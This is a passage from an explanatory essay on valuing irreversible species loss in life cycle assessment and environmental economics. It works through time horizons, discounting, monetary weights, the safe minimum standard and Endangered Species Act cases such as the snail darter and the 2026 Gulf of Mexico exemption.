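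Suppose a company clears one hectare of forest, grows coffee there for 30 years and leaves. The farm removes 40% of the species. 200 years after the company leaves, 5% of the original species are still missing, and they never return. The temporary drop is 35%. The score is 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 for occupation, 0.5 × 0.35 × 200 = 35 for transformation and 0.05 × 500 = 25 for the permanent loss, which gives a total of 70.5.

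The guideline then assigns the transformation and permanent impacts to the first 20 years of harvests. The score for coffee therefore falls from 3.35 in year 20 to 0.35 in year 21, although the lost species have not returned. Koellner and colleagues took the 20-year period from rules for carbon emissions and admit that any number here is arbitrary. Without such a rule, however, an analyst would have to assign the whole loss to the first year's coffee or spread it over all future harvests.

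The 500-year limit also makes permanent loss look much like slow recovery. If a forest loses all its species and regains them steadily over 1,000 years, it scores 375 per hectare for the first 500 years. A forest that never recovers scores 500, only a third more.

Koellner and colleagues write that adding permanent and temporary impacts combines different kinds of harm, since a permanent impact reduces what the land can become in future. Their working group couldn't agree on whether to combine the two, so they advise analysts to test how much the choice changes the result. The straight line is also doubtful. Souza, Teixeira and Ostermann (2014), in *Assessing biodiversity loss due to land use with Life Cycle Assessment*, object that it oversimplifies a changing, unpredictable process, and that some of the model's assumptions conflict with observations.

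### Endemic species as a separate category

A species is endemic to a region if it lives nowhere else. In *Land Use in Life Cycle Assessment*, de Baan, Mutel and colleagues (2013) treat the loss of a non-endemic species from an ecoregion through land use as regional and reversible, and the loss of an endemic species as global and irreversible. Their abstract gives no time horizon for the irreversible losses. A count of extinct species doesn't need one, but an analyst would have to choose one to add that count to species-years.

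This method handles the snail much better, because it would count the snail's loss as permanent. The forests of Halmahera in Indonesia have 50 mammal species, seven of them endemic, so the method would count the loss of those seven as permanent and the loss of the other 43 as reversible. But the result depends on where the borders between ecoregions lie. A frog that lives only in two neighbouring ecoregions is endemic to neither, so the method would count its extinction as two reversible losses.

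A later method from the same research group in Zurich dropped the separate column. In *Towards improved assessment of environmental impacts embodied in agriculture and forestry products* (2015), Abhishek multiplies regional losses by a score much like a GEP to estimate irreversible global loss. For land that people convert, the formula also multiplies by half the ecosystem's recovery time. Recovery takes about 350 years on average, so an extinction caused by clearing forest counts as about 175 years of harm, as if the species gradually came back. Three of the ten mammal species on the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe live nowhere else, and if one went extinct, regrowth would not bring it back.

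The study of European food and *From Farm to Flavor* both avoid the difficulty by omitting land conversion, so neither assigns a duration to what was lost when the land was first cleared.

### Why the total has no limit

A missing species adds one species-year of loss each year, so the loss after T years is T species-years. The total grows without limit if the species never returns, whereas it stops at 50 species-years if the species returns after 50 years.

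In *Key Elements in a Framework for Land Use Impact Assessment Within LCA*, Milà i Canals, Bauer and colleagues (2007) noticed this in an earlier framework for land use, where the score for permanent damage keeps growing as the assessment period gets longer. They also asked why anyone would include reversible harm if the period is infinite, since any permanent harm would outweigh it.

Their proposals are more varied than the later guideline's. An analyst could add a written note that the change is permanent, or pretend that the land recovers after a very long time, such as 10,000 years. They also recommend calculating every factor twice, once over an infinite or very long period and once over 100 years. The table shows what several treatments of time imply, in species-years, for one species.

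| Treatment of time | Permanent loss | 50-year absence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year horizon | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 500-year horizon | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Pretended recovery over 10,000 years | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Discounting at 3% a year, no horizon | 33.3 | 25.9 | 1.3 |
| Discounting at 1% a year, no horizon | 100 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| No horizon and no discounting | no finite total | 50 | unlimited |

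Discounting gives each later year less weight. With continuous discounting at rate r, a loss t years from now counts e^(−rt) times as much as the same loss today. A permanent loss of one species then adds up to 1/r, and an absence of T years to (1 − e^(−rT))/r. At 3%, the first 50 years carry 78% of the total weight, so a permanent loss counts only about 29% more than a 50-year absence.

No species lasts forever, so the total loss from an extinction is finite even without an arbitrary cut-off. At a natural rate of 0.1 to 2 extinctions per million species-years, an average species survives for between 500,000 and 10 million years. An extinction today would remove about that many species-years, or 10,000 to 200,000 times as many as a 50-year absence. This calculation leaves out any new species that the extinct one might have given rise to.

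With any of the shorter horizons, the mountain dam still scores better than the lowland dam, despite the loss of the snail. Suppose the mountain springs held 20 species and the dam drives out ten, including the snail. Over 500 years, the mountain dam's score rises from 25 to 47.5, against 1,000 for the lowland dam. The scores would be equal only over 19,550 years. With 3% discounting, the lowland dam still looks 39 times worse, instead of 40. The main problem is that the score counts the snail as a twentieth of the species in one square kilometre, and a longer time horizon does little to correct that.

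### Cutting off the future

A fixed horizon is easy to explain and keeps permanent and temporary harm in the same unit. It is also practical, because nobody can say much about land use 800 years from now. Climate researchers already use horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years to compare greenhouse gases, so an LCA that does the same for land is at least consistent with that practice.

But some harms are easier to forecast than others. It is hard to predict whether a forest will have recovered by the year 2800, but easy to predict that an extinct snail will still be extinct. A time horizon that ends before then excludes both outcomes. It also makes slow extinctions look less harmful. If a project dooms a species that survives for another 450 years, a 500-year assessment counts 50 years of absence, the same as for a species that disappears tomorrow and returns 50 years later.

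The time horizon can also be a large value judgement that looks like a technical setting. Moving from 100 to 500 years makes an extinction count five times as much, and few readers would think to check for that choice. Koellner and colleagues ask analysts to state openly that it is a value judgement. This helps, but readers still need to see the result with other horizons to know whether the choice matters.

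### Discounting the future

Economists have good reasons to discount money, because money that a government doesn't spend today can earn a return, and if people keep getting richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them than it does now. There is also some chance each year that a catastrophe will make the calculation irrelevant. If that chance is constant, it works exactly like a discount rate, and so does a constant yearly chance that scientists revive the species. With a 0.1% chance of revival each year, the species would be gone for 1,000 years on average.

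Those reasons support different rates. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe or revival justifies a rate of 0.1%, and most of a 3% rate has to come from returns on investment and rising incomes. Neither applies well to species. No investment made now can produce more of an extinct species later. People may well be richer in 2100, but they will have fewer species, so each remaining one may be worth more to them.

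If the value of a species rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the effective rate is 1%, and a permanent loss comes to 100 times the first year's loss, instead of about 33 times if the value stayed constant. If the value also rises by 3% a year, the total is unlimited. An economist who wants a finite total therefore has to claim that the value of species will always grow more slowly than the discount rate, and no evidence could settle whether it will.

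Discounting also faces a moral objection. In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight just because they come later. At a 3% discount rate, losing one species today counts as much as losing 3.3 million species in 500 years, which is about twice the number of land species that scientists have named. Very few people would accept that trade if asked directly.

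Governments sometimes reduce this effect by using a rate that falls over time. The UK Treasury has recommended 3.5% for the first 30 years, dropping in steps to 1% after 300. Under this schedule, a permanent loss still counts as only about 1.3 times as bad as a 50-year absence, because the high early rates remove most of the weight of later years. The rate would have to be about 0.2% from the start to produce even the ratio of ten that a 500-year horizon gives.

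### Using neither

Using neither device preserves the permanence of the loss but makes the total hard to use, because one extinction and two extinctions both add up to infinity. An analyst can partly fix this by comparing running totals, since the total for two extinctions is higher than the total for one in every year. Comparing long-run averages also works, since a permanent loss averages one missing species per year and a temporary loss averages zero. Under either method, an extinction still outweighs any amount of temporary harm, and whether it should is a moral question.

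The simplest alternative is to report extinctions separately, as de Baan and colleagues do and as the written note from Milà i Canals and colleagues would. This loses no information and needs no time horizon. It doesn't rank the two dams, so the government has to decide how many square kilometres of damaged floodplain it would accept to save a snail species. A single score also includes an answer to that question, but usually an implicit one.

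### Counting climate tipping points

LCA researchers have also tried to include irreversible change in the sum without using a long time horizon. A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the Earth system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly, as when the West Antarctic ice sheet collapses. The usual LCA factors for greenhouse gases leave out these thresholds. *Development of climate tipping damage metric for life-cycle assessment* (Fabbri, Owsianiak and colleagues, 2022) introduces a factor that counts each emission's contribution to crossing them.

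The calculation starts with how much more greenhouse gas the atmosphere can take before a tipping point. The researchers divide the effect of one kilogram of gas by this remaining capacity and repeat the division for every tipping point still ahead. They add up the fractions and multiply by the share of species that further warming is likely to eliminate:

factor = (sum of the fractions of capacity used) × (species loss expected at the last tipping point − species loss expected in the year of emission)

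Suppose an emission uses up one trillionth of the capacity, and warming is expected to raise species loss from 5% to 16% by the last tipping point. The emission's score is one trillionth of that 11-percentage-point increase, or 0.11 trillionths of all species.

Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, so the team simulated 10,000 possible sequences of 13 tipping points. For a kilogram of carbon dioxide, the factors for global extinctions range from 2.3×10⁻¹⁷ to 1.1×10⁻¹⁵ PDF, depending mostly on the year of emission. They are highest for emissions just before several thresholds are likely to be crossed.

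This can change the ranking of products. The team compared plastics that break down in landfill and release carbon dioxide and methane. Under RCP6, a fairly high-emission scenario, a plastic that breaks down quickly after a 20-year delay scores twice as high as the same plastic breaking down immediately, because its gases escape closer to the tipping points. ReCiPe gives both the same score. By the team's measure, a company that stores carbon in its products for 20 years could be doing harm that the usual measure would miss.

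The metric is less successful at counting irreversibility. Its unit is a share of species, without years, because the years cancel out in the division, so analysts can't add it to scores in PDF·yr. Fabbri and colleagues suggest multiplying it by the number of years from 2021 to the last expected tipping point, which is 70 to 97 depending on the scenario. That would end the count of permanent losses within a century, much sooner than the 500 years in the land-use guideline.

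The factors are also nearly the same for extinction and local loss. Under RCP6, the global factors range from 13% lower to 5% higher than the local ones. Fabbri and colleagues say the two mean different things, and suspect that the forecasts of global extinction they used may describe local losses. They also count only the extra warming from tipping, not direct damage such as the death of the Amazon forest, so the true species loss is probably higher.

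Tipping points also produce an oddity like the one with the two frogs. Once the climate passes a tipping point, that point drops out of the sum, and the factor for the next kilogram emitted falls. After the last one, the factor is zero. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out which emissions can still trigger a change, but readers could easily mistake a falling score for a safer climate. Crossing a tipping point isn't always irreversible. One of the 13 is the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, and climate models suggest the ice would return within decades if the planet cooled.

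### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, gave a reason to be careful with irreversible choices. If a decision-maker will learn something useful later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. This argument doesn't depend on adding up an endless loss.

Suppose a government can develop a valley now or preserve it for one period and choose again. Development yields 6 in each of two periods, so developing now is worth 12. Preserving yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it yields 20 or 0 with equal chance, depending, say, on whether a plant there contains a useful drug.

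If the government learns which case it is in before the second choice, it will keep the valley in the good case and get 20, and develop it in the bad case and get 6. Waiting is therefore worth 13 on average. If it learns nothing, its best second choice is to keep preserving, and waiting is worth only 10. The difference of 3 is the option value. Developing now is worth 12, so the government will wait only if it counts the option value. This holds even if it is indifferent to risk.

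The option value of 3 comes entirely from the bad case, where learning lets the government build and earn 6 instead of nothing. If the good outcome were worth 30 instead of 20, the option value would still be 3, because it measures the benefit of being free to change course, not the worth of the plant. If the government would protect the valley whatever it learned, the option value would be zero.

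The argument therefore justifies waiting less often than people sometimes claim. If the good outcome is worth only 16, the option value is still 3, but waiting is worth 11 and developing now is better. If preserving will yield either 14 or 8, learning which can't change the decision, because both are more than the 6 from developing later. The option value is then zero, and the government should develop now, for 12 instead of 11. Information also has to arrive in time. After almost 60 years, nobody has settled whether the Bosnian snail survives, and few investors would wait that long.

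Sometimes development itself provides the information. Suppose the government can only find out about the plant by building a road and a small settlement on a tenth of the valley. If all the values scale with area, developing that tenth yields 1.2 over the two periods, and the rest is worth nine tenths of 13, or 11.7. The total of 12.9 is higher than the value of either developing the whole valley or leaving it alone. A small irreversible step is therefore the best choice, provided the plant doesn't grow only on that tenth.

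Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a hydropower dam in the valley would replace a coal plant, waiting means more carbon dioxide, and the extra warming could drive a species elsewhere extinct. In the original example, waiting is better by only 1, so building now would be better if delay caused a permanent loss worth more than that. The government would then have to estimate the losses from both building and waiting, including the value of the species it might lose by waiting.

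## Putting a price on extinction

Suppose the mountain dam would replace a coal plant and save 200 years of healthy life that people would otherwise lose to smoke, but would drive the snail extinct. To combine these two effects in a single score, the analyst needs weights that express how much people care about each kind of harm.

An analyst can do without weights only if one option is at least as good as the others on every count. The international LCA standard bars companies from using weighted scores in public claims that one product is better than another, but allows companies to use such scores internally. Governments increasingly express weights in money. The European Commission's *Monetary valuation in Life Cycle Assessment* describes the results as "decision-ready". The German environment agency (UBA) lists its recommended values in the *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (2026),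 which has a chapter on ecosystem services and biodiversity.

### Where weights come from

The GLAM project's weighting group compared 27 methods for obtaining weights and reported in December 2025 that none fully met all 16 of its criteria. Most of the methods relevant to species fall into a few families.

Economists often try to estimate willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to get or keep something. They can infer it from behaviour, such as what people spend on travel to a nature reserve or how much more they pay for a house near a clean lake. Most species, such as a snail in an underground spring, don't affect this kind of spending, so the only option is a survey.

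Another approach values damage at the cost of preventing or repairing it. This works fairly well for a polluted river, but no one can repair an extinction, and the cost of preventing one is a poor guide to its importance. If moving the snails to another spring cost €50,000, that would be a good reason to move them, but it wouldn't show that the species was worth €50,000.

Panels of experts or citizens can also weight each kind of harm by assigning it points. Their answers mean little unless the panelists know how much of each harm they are comparing, since "health 60, nature 40" could refer to a slight illness and a mass extinction. Weights can also be based on how far a harm exceeds a political or scientific target, but these measure distance from the target, not how much of one harm people would accept to avoid another.

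### What 3,198 people chose

GLAM's own weights come from a survey of 3,198 people. Most of them made nine choices, each between today's levels of harm and two alternatives with more of some harms and less of others. The researchers used these choices to calculate weights of 0.42 for human health, 0.31 for ecosystems and 0.26 for natural resources and the services that ecosystems provide. Respondents in high-income countries gave ecosystems the most weight (0.41), while those in low-income countries gave health 0.54 and ecosystems 0.24.

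As a check, the researchers also told some respondents that the average person loses 19 days of healthy life a year, and told others 55 days. They told everyone that 12% of land species are at risk of extinction. If people had a firm view of how many healthy days a species is worth, the weight on health relative to ecosystems should have been nearly three times as high in the 55-day group. It was only about a quarter higher, rising from 0.40 for health and 0.33 for ecosystems to 0.45 and 0.30.

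Using these weights as GLAM intends would therefore give two different exchange rates. Keeping 1% of land species out of danger for a year is worth 1.3 healthy days per person in the 19-day group and 3.1 in the other. People seem to have responded more to the percentages on the cards than to the amounts behind them.

### Weidema's price for a hectare

An older method starts from what people can afford. Weidema (2009), in *Using the budget constraint to monetarise impact assessment results*, reasons that an average person can't pay more than an average year's income for an extra year of life. The method measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year at full well-being, so the relevant income is what people could produce if everyone were at full well-being. Weidema estimates this income at €74,000, with a range of €62,000 to €84,000.

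That cap is generous, since one based on what people actually earn would be much lower. *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, a chapter of the UK Treasury's 2021 Dasgupta Review of the economics of biodiversity, puts average world income in 2019 at about 15,000 dollars.

The next step is to convert nature into the same unit. A biodiversity-adjusted hectare-year (BAHY) is one hectare with all its species for one year, which equals 10,000 PDF·m²·yr. Weidema values one BAHY at €1,400, so a healthy year of human life is worth about 52 BAHYs.

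This exchange rate has a much weaker basis than the price of a healthy year. The income cap limits that price, but it can't determine how many hectares the year is worth. Weidema wanted to derive the exchange rate from studies in which people choose between nature and their own well-being, but found only one that was general enough. The €1,400 is a "temporary proxy", with a range of €350 to €3,500. *Impact assessment with option of full monetarisation*, a page from Weidema's consultancy that lists projects as recent as November 2022, still describes it as temporary.

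The price gives a strange result when applied worldwide. Removing every species from all 108 million square kilometres of land for a year would cost about €15 trillion. At Weidema's exchange rate, that equals roughly nine days of healthy life for each of 8 billion people, or 23 days at the top of the range.

Weidema could fairly object that these prices are for small changes and don't measure the value of nature as a whole (*It is not about money!*, Weidema 2016). But then the price should rise as nature gets scarcer, and an analyst who uses a fixed €1,400 charges the same for the last hectare as for the first.

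At this price, the lowland dam does €140 million of damage and the mountain dam €3.5 million. The price is uncertain, but a different price wouldn't change the ranking, because both figures would rise or fall in proportion.

How the analyst counts the snail matters far more than the choice of price, which could change the result by a factor of ten. If the snail is counted as one of 20 species in a single square kilometre, its absence costs €7,000 a year. If it is counted as one of the 1.6 million land species in ReCiPe's average density, its absence costs about €9.5 million a year, or 1,350 times as much. With 3% discounting, the permanent loss comes to €233,000 or €315 million, compared with about €73 million for the whole lowland dam.

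### Does every loss have a finite price?

Behind the budget-constraint method is a more general argument:

1. The value of something is what people would give up for it.
2. People have only a finite amount to give up.
3. Therefore every loss has a finite price.

The argument depends on whether people are paying to prevent a loss or being paid to accept one. The second premise limits what people can pay, but not the compensation they might demand. A villager who earns €10,000 a year can't pay more than that each year to save the snail, but could refuse €10 million offered for letting it die.

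Whether to measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept compensation depends on who has the right to decide. If the villagers are entitled to intact springs, the dam builder must buy their consent. The villagers have to pay to stop the flooding only if the builder is entitled to flood the springs. An analyst who measures only willingness to pay is therefore, in effect, assuming that the builder has that right.

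In practice, people want far more in compensation than they are willing to pay. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page about the eco-costs method, which prices pollution by the cost of preventing it, says willingness to pay is usually a tenth of the compensation people want. In 2002 John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that the compensation was on average about seven times willingness to pay. Some of the gap arises because survey respondents lose nothing by demanding a very large sum.

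Other people reject the first premise and refuse to trade species for money. In 1995 Clive Spash and Nick Hanley found that a significant proportion of the people they surveyed would not exchange biodiversity for other goods, although many also had little idea what biodiversity was. Analysts have no good way to include people who refuse. Suppose 75 people would each pay €20 to save the snail and 25 won't name a figure because they think species shouldn't be for sale. If the analyst leaves out the 25, the average is €20. Counting them as zero lowers it to €15, even though they are the people who object most strongly to losing the snail.

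Probably few people literally put species above everything else. Anyone who did would spend all their money on even slight reductions in extinction risk, and almost nobody does. More plausibly, people accept small risks to species but would refuse any sum of money for the certain extinction of one. They have a price for a small risk, but multiplying it wouldn't give a price for a certain extinction.

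Payment also gives richer people more influence. Weidema corrects for this by weighting each payment by the inverse of the payer's income, so that €10 from someone who earns €1,000 counts as much as €1,000 from someone who earns €100,000. This fixes the problem for people alive today, but it can't give any influence to people who haven't been born yet, because they make no payments to weight.

Weidema accepts that concern for other species, or for any group without power over the decision, can only be a concession from those who do the valuing. This correctly describes who decides, but it also means that the price measures how much the present generation cares. If that generation cared nothing about its descendants, a plant that only the descendants would need would have a price of zero. Counting the descendants as if they could pay wouldn't guarantee a finite price, because without discounting,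 equal yearly payments that continue forever add up to an infinite total.

The argument supports the narrower conclusion that people alive today will pay only a finite amount to prevent any given loss. This can help a government decide how much of this year's budget to spend on the snail, but it doesn't follow that there is a sum of money that would make up for losing it.

### Can other goods replace nature?

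Economists have argued for decades about whether anything can make up for lost nature. Supporters of weak sustainability, such as Robert Solow, hold that a country can use up its forests and minerals if it builds enough machinery, skills and knowledge to keep people as well off as before. Supporters of strong sustainability, such as Herman Daly, answer that extra fishing boats are useless without fish. They want to keep at least some kinds of nature intact, however much else people produce.

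A simple formula shows what depends on this. Let C be the goods people consume and N the amount of nature they have. If both matter equally, a standard measure of well-being is (C^r + N^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ. The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, is higher when goods can replace nature more easily. When σ is 1, well-being depends on C × N instead. The price of one more unit of nature, measured in goods, is then:

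price of nature = (C ÷ N)^(1/σ)

If people start with 100 units each of goods and nature, the price is 1. If nature shrinks to one unit, the price rises to 10 when σ is 2, to 100 when σ is 1 and to 10,000 when σ is 0.5. In all three cases, the price rises without limit as nature approaches zero, so a very high price doesn't prove that nature is irreplaceable. The better test is whether extra goods could make up for losing all of nature. The table shows how many goods people would need in total to be as well off as before.

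| Nature left, out of 100 | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 129 | 133 | 150 |
| 50 | 167 | 200 | no amount is enough |
| 10 | 284 | 1,000 | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 400 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Willingness to pay does not reflect these differences. To stop nature falling from 100 to 50, people would pay at most 50 of their 100 goods in all three cases, because the formula is symmetric in C and N, so 50 goods with 100 units of nature is exactly as good as 100 goods with 50. To accept the same fall, they would need 67 extra goods if σ is 2 and 100 extra if σ is 1, and no finite amount would be enough if σ is 0.5. Michael Hanemann made the general point in 1991 that the gap between payment and compensation can be huge when a good has no close substitute. A survey of willingness to pay might therefore find a modest amount even when no sum of money could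 make up for the loss.

Much also depends on what N stands for. If N is the number of species on land, losing one snail out of 1.6 million species barely changes it. If N represents only the snail species, it drops from one to zero in a single step. Supporters of strong sustainability usually have in mind things people can't live without, such as fertile soil and pollination, and there is no evidence that anyone depends on the snail. Their argument applies to the snail only if each species matters in its own right, which is a moral claim that can't be tested with the formula.

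### The Dasgupta Review

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, who led the Treasury's review, leans towards the strong side. The Review treats the economy as part of nature, and argues that because nature is finite, neither output nor total wealth can grow forever. The chapter finds that humanity's demands on the living world exceed the rate at which it regenerates, and that the gap is widening. People can meet the excess demand only by running down the stock of nature.

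But the Review's measure of progress, inclusive wealth, still adds together produced capital (such as roads and factories), human capital (such as health and education) and natural capital, each valued at a price meant to reflect its contribution to well-being. The Review cites estimates that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person doubled, human capital per person rose by about 13%, and natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Whether people became wealthier overall depends on the prices, which depend in turn on how easily produced and human capital can replace natural capital.

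Economic growth should also have been raising those prices. According to the chapter, world output grew 13-fold between 1950 and 2019. Under the formula above, a 13-fold rise in goods would raise the price of nature 13-fold if σ is 1 and 169-fold if σ is 0.5, even if no nature had been lost.

For extinction, the chapter recommends limits on habitat destruction rather than relying on a price, because inspectors can observe habitat destruction, whereas estimates of the number of species range from 8 million to 20 million. Its example is the roughly 5,000 bird species of tropical rainforests. Clearing half of the remaining forest over a century would eventually eliminate about 650 of them, and keeping the loss to ten would mean clearing no more than 0.8%.

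The chapter equates the loss of 650 species with 650 E/MSY for all birds and calls this 65 or 650 times the natural rate. The 65 should be 6,500, because the natural rates it uses are 0.1 and 1 E/MSY. The mistake doesn't affect the case for limiting habitat loss. That case also counts against charging developers for each extinction, because a government can't bill a developer for wiping out a species of mite that nobody has described.

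### Prices that nobody states

Weidema's main reply to critics of pricing is that people can't avoid making choices. Any government that builds one of the two dams has traded some things for others, whether or not it wrote down a price.

Suppose the lowland dam costs €30 million more to build, its only advantage is that it saves the snail, and the government chooses it. The government has then treated the snail as worth at least €30 million. If it later refuses to spend €2 million to save a similar snail in the next valley, it has treated that snail as worth less than €2 million. It might have saved 15 species instead of one by building the mountain dam and spending the €30 million elsewhere. The best reason to use an explicit price is that it would have exposed this inconsistency.

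Inferring prices from decisions has limits, though. The choice of the lowland dam shows only that the snail's implicit price was at least €30 million. The government would have made the same choice if it had thought the snail was worth €40 million or beyond price. A decision to wait may reflect only option value. Someone who refuses €1,000 for their vote may think that votes aren't for sale, rather than that theirs is worth more than €1,000. Likewise, a government that avoids causing an extinction may be obeying a law against it.

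A single price also leaves out the government's role in the two snail decisions. In one, the government would have wiped out a species itself, and in the other, it declined to pay for a rescue. Many people think causing an extinction is worse than failing to prevent one. If they are right, a government could, without contradiction, refuse to flood the springs for any sum while spending only a limited amount on saving species from other threats.

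## Forbidding extinction instead of weighing it

If a government would not flood the springs for any sum, yet spends only a limited amount on rescuing other species, it is following a rule about its own conduct. Such a rule can take several forms, which lead to different decisions in hard cases.

### Three rules

An absolute ban forbids the government from causing an extinction, whatever the benefits. It rules out the mountain dam but allows the lowland dam. If surveyors then found a fish that lived only in the lowland river, the ban would rule out that dam too, and the country would have neither.

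Lexical priority ranks options by how many extinctions they involve and uses everything else only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. With the rare fish in the lowland river, each dam causes one extinction, so a government that has to build one of them can pick the cheaper. But lexical priority covers extinctions from any cause. The government would also have to spend its health budget on threatened snails for as long as the money reduced the number of extinctions, which even people who refuse to trade species for money rarely want.

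The safe minimum standard requires the government to keep a population large enough to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably high. An extra €30 million for the lowland dam might be acceptable, but an extra €30 billion probably wouldn't be.

### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the standard in a 1952 book on resource conservation. He argued that some renewable resources have a "critical zone". Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, explain that a species enters this zone when it has so few members or so little habitat left that its survival is in doubt. Keeping a species out of the zone meets the standard. Ciriacy-Wantrup defined the zone partly by cost, as conditions that make it "uneconomical to halt or reverse depletion", so a species can be in the zone even if biologists could still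 save it at great expense.

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, called for avoiding extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. Bishop treated how large is unacceptable as a question of fairness between generations. The costs include wardens and breeding programmes, the income people give up by leaving habitat alone, and any damage the species does, such as wolves killing livestock.

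The standard's practical appeal is that nobody has to value the snail before applying it. Engineers can estimate what it costs to spare the springs, and the government can then ask whether that is too much to demand of people alive today. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, whom Bishop and Scott quote, say the standard keeps biodiversity out of routine trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain.

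Critics can rightly answer that nobody can call €30 million too much without some idea of what it buys. Bishop and Scott largely accept this. They call the standard a "soft constraint" and suspect that most of its supporters could imagine cases where society should choose extinction. The standard still changes the default, because society saves the snail unless someone makes a convincing case against saving it, even if the measured benefits fall somewhat short of the cost.

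Some economists doubt that losing one species usually costs much. In 1996 David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated the value of one more species to drug research at about $33,000, using assumptions that favoured a high figure. Bishop and Scott reply that decision-makers don't even know all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, so an average over the known ones may miss the largest losses. This is a fair point about losing many species, but a weaker one about losing a single snail species. Saving a species could also have unforeseen harms, since it might turn out to spread a disease.

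### The argument from the worst case

Bishop tried to derive the standard from game theory by treating the decision as a game against nature. The player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called minimax.

Suppose it costs 10 to save a plant that might contain a drug, and an epidemic would cost 100 without the drug. The losses are:

| What happens | Loss if the plant survives | Loss if it dies out |
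|---|---|---|
| No epidemic | 10 | 0 |
| Epidemic, and the plant contains the drug | 10 | 100 |
| Epidemic, and the plant doesn't contain it | 110 | 100 |

If the plant certainly contains the drug and only the epidemic is in doubt, the third row no longer applies. The worst outcome is then 10 with the plant and 100 without it, so saving it is the minimax choice.

Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, pointed out in 1991 that an equally plausible game gives the opposite answer. If the epidemic is certain and only the plant's contents are in doubt, the first row drops out instead. The largest possible loss is now 110 if people save the plant, because they pay to save it and may suffer the epidemic anyway, and 100 if they don't. Minimax therefore favours extinction. They concluded that game theory can't justify the safe minimum standard.

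A real government faces both uncertainties, so all three rows apply. Minimax then favours extinction even if saving the plant costs only 1, since 101 is still worse than 100.

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argued that game theory can support the standard after all. One way is to minimize regret, which is the gap between the loss people suffer and the smallest loss they could have had in the same circumstances. Saving the plant never causes a regret above 10, while letting it die can cause a regret of 90. Minimizing regret favors saving the plant in both games and in the combined one, as long as saving it costs less than 50, and this limit is a version of the "unless the cost is too high" clause.

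But minimizing regret also ignores probabilities. The government would give up as many as 50 points to save the plant even if the chance that it contained the drug were one in a billion, which would make the drug's average benefit a ten-millionth of a point. Choosing a decision rule already involves deciding how cautious to be, so the case for the standard has to rest on ethics or on distrust of the probabilities.

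### The snail darter

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 came close to an absolute ban on federal agencies driving species to extinction. Section 7 required them to make sure that nothing they carried out, funded or authorized would jeopardize the survival of a species listed as endangered or threatened.

That same year a biologist discovered the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was already building the Tellico Dam there. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to "halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost".

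Congress reacted within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the God Squad, which consists of six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the members can exempt a project only if they find that it has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters regionally or nationally, and that the applicant has acted in good faith. The amended Act therefore resembled a safe minimum standard, with a special procedure for deciding when the cost of protecting a species was too high.

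In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, because its benefits didn't justify even the cost of finishing it. On the same day it exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, with conditions to protect whooping cranes downstream. The ban and the cost test had both protected the fish at Tellico, but Congress had written both and could override them. It then exempted Tellico in a spending bill, and the reservoir filled.

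The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some to another river, others turned up elsewhere, and the government took the fish off the endangered species list in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near's group at Yale concluded that the snail darter had always been a population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. If they are right, the most famous extinction case in American law concerned the possible loss of a local population, not a species. Any rule that applies only to whole species depends on how taxonomists separate one species from another.

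The ban has obstructed development less than the case suggests. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined more than 88,000 reviews of federal projects by the US Fish and Wildlife Service between 2008 and 2015. None of these reviews stopped a project or forced extensive changes to it by finding that it would jeopardize a species. This may be because developers adjusted their plans early or because officials were reluctant to make such findings.

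### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

The committee granted its second exemption in 1992, for some timber sales in northern spotted owl habitat in Oregon. The government withdrew the exemption after a lawsuit. The committee didn't meet again until 31 March 2026, when it unanimously exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico.

The main species at stake is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 estimate of 51 animals. It also says the National Marine Fisheries Service had found that drilling could jeopardize the species without precautions such as measures against ship strikes. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones through 2029, and activity on a lease can last 40 years.

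The members used a clause that nobody had invoked before, instead of weighing the whale against the oil. Under that clause, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. In the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the members conclude that the usual application process and standards don't apply in such cases, but the Congressional Research Service considers the law unclear on that point. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. Randall and Farmer had wanted a "serious and searching decision process" before anyone relaxed the safe minimum standard.

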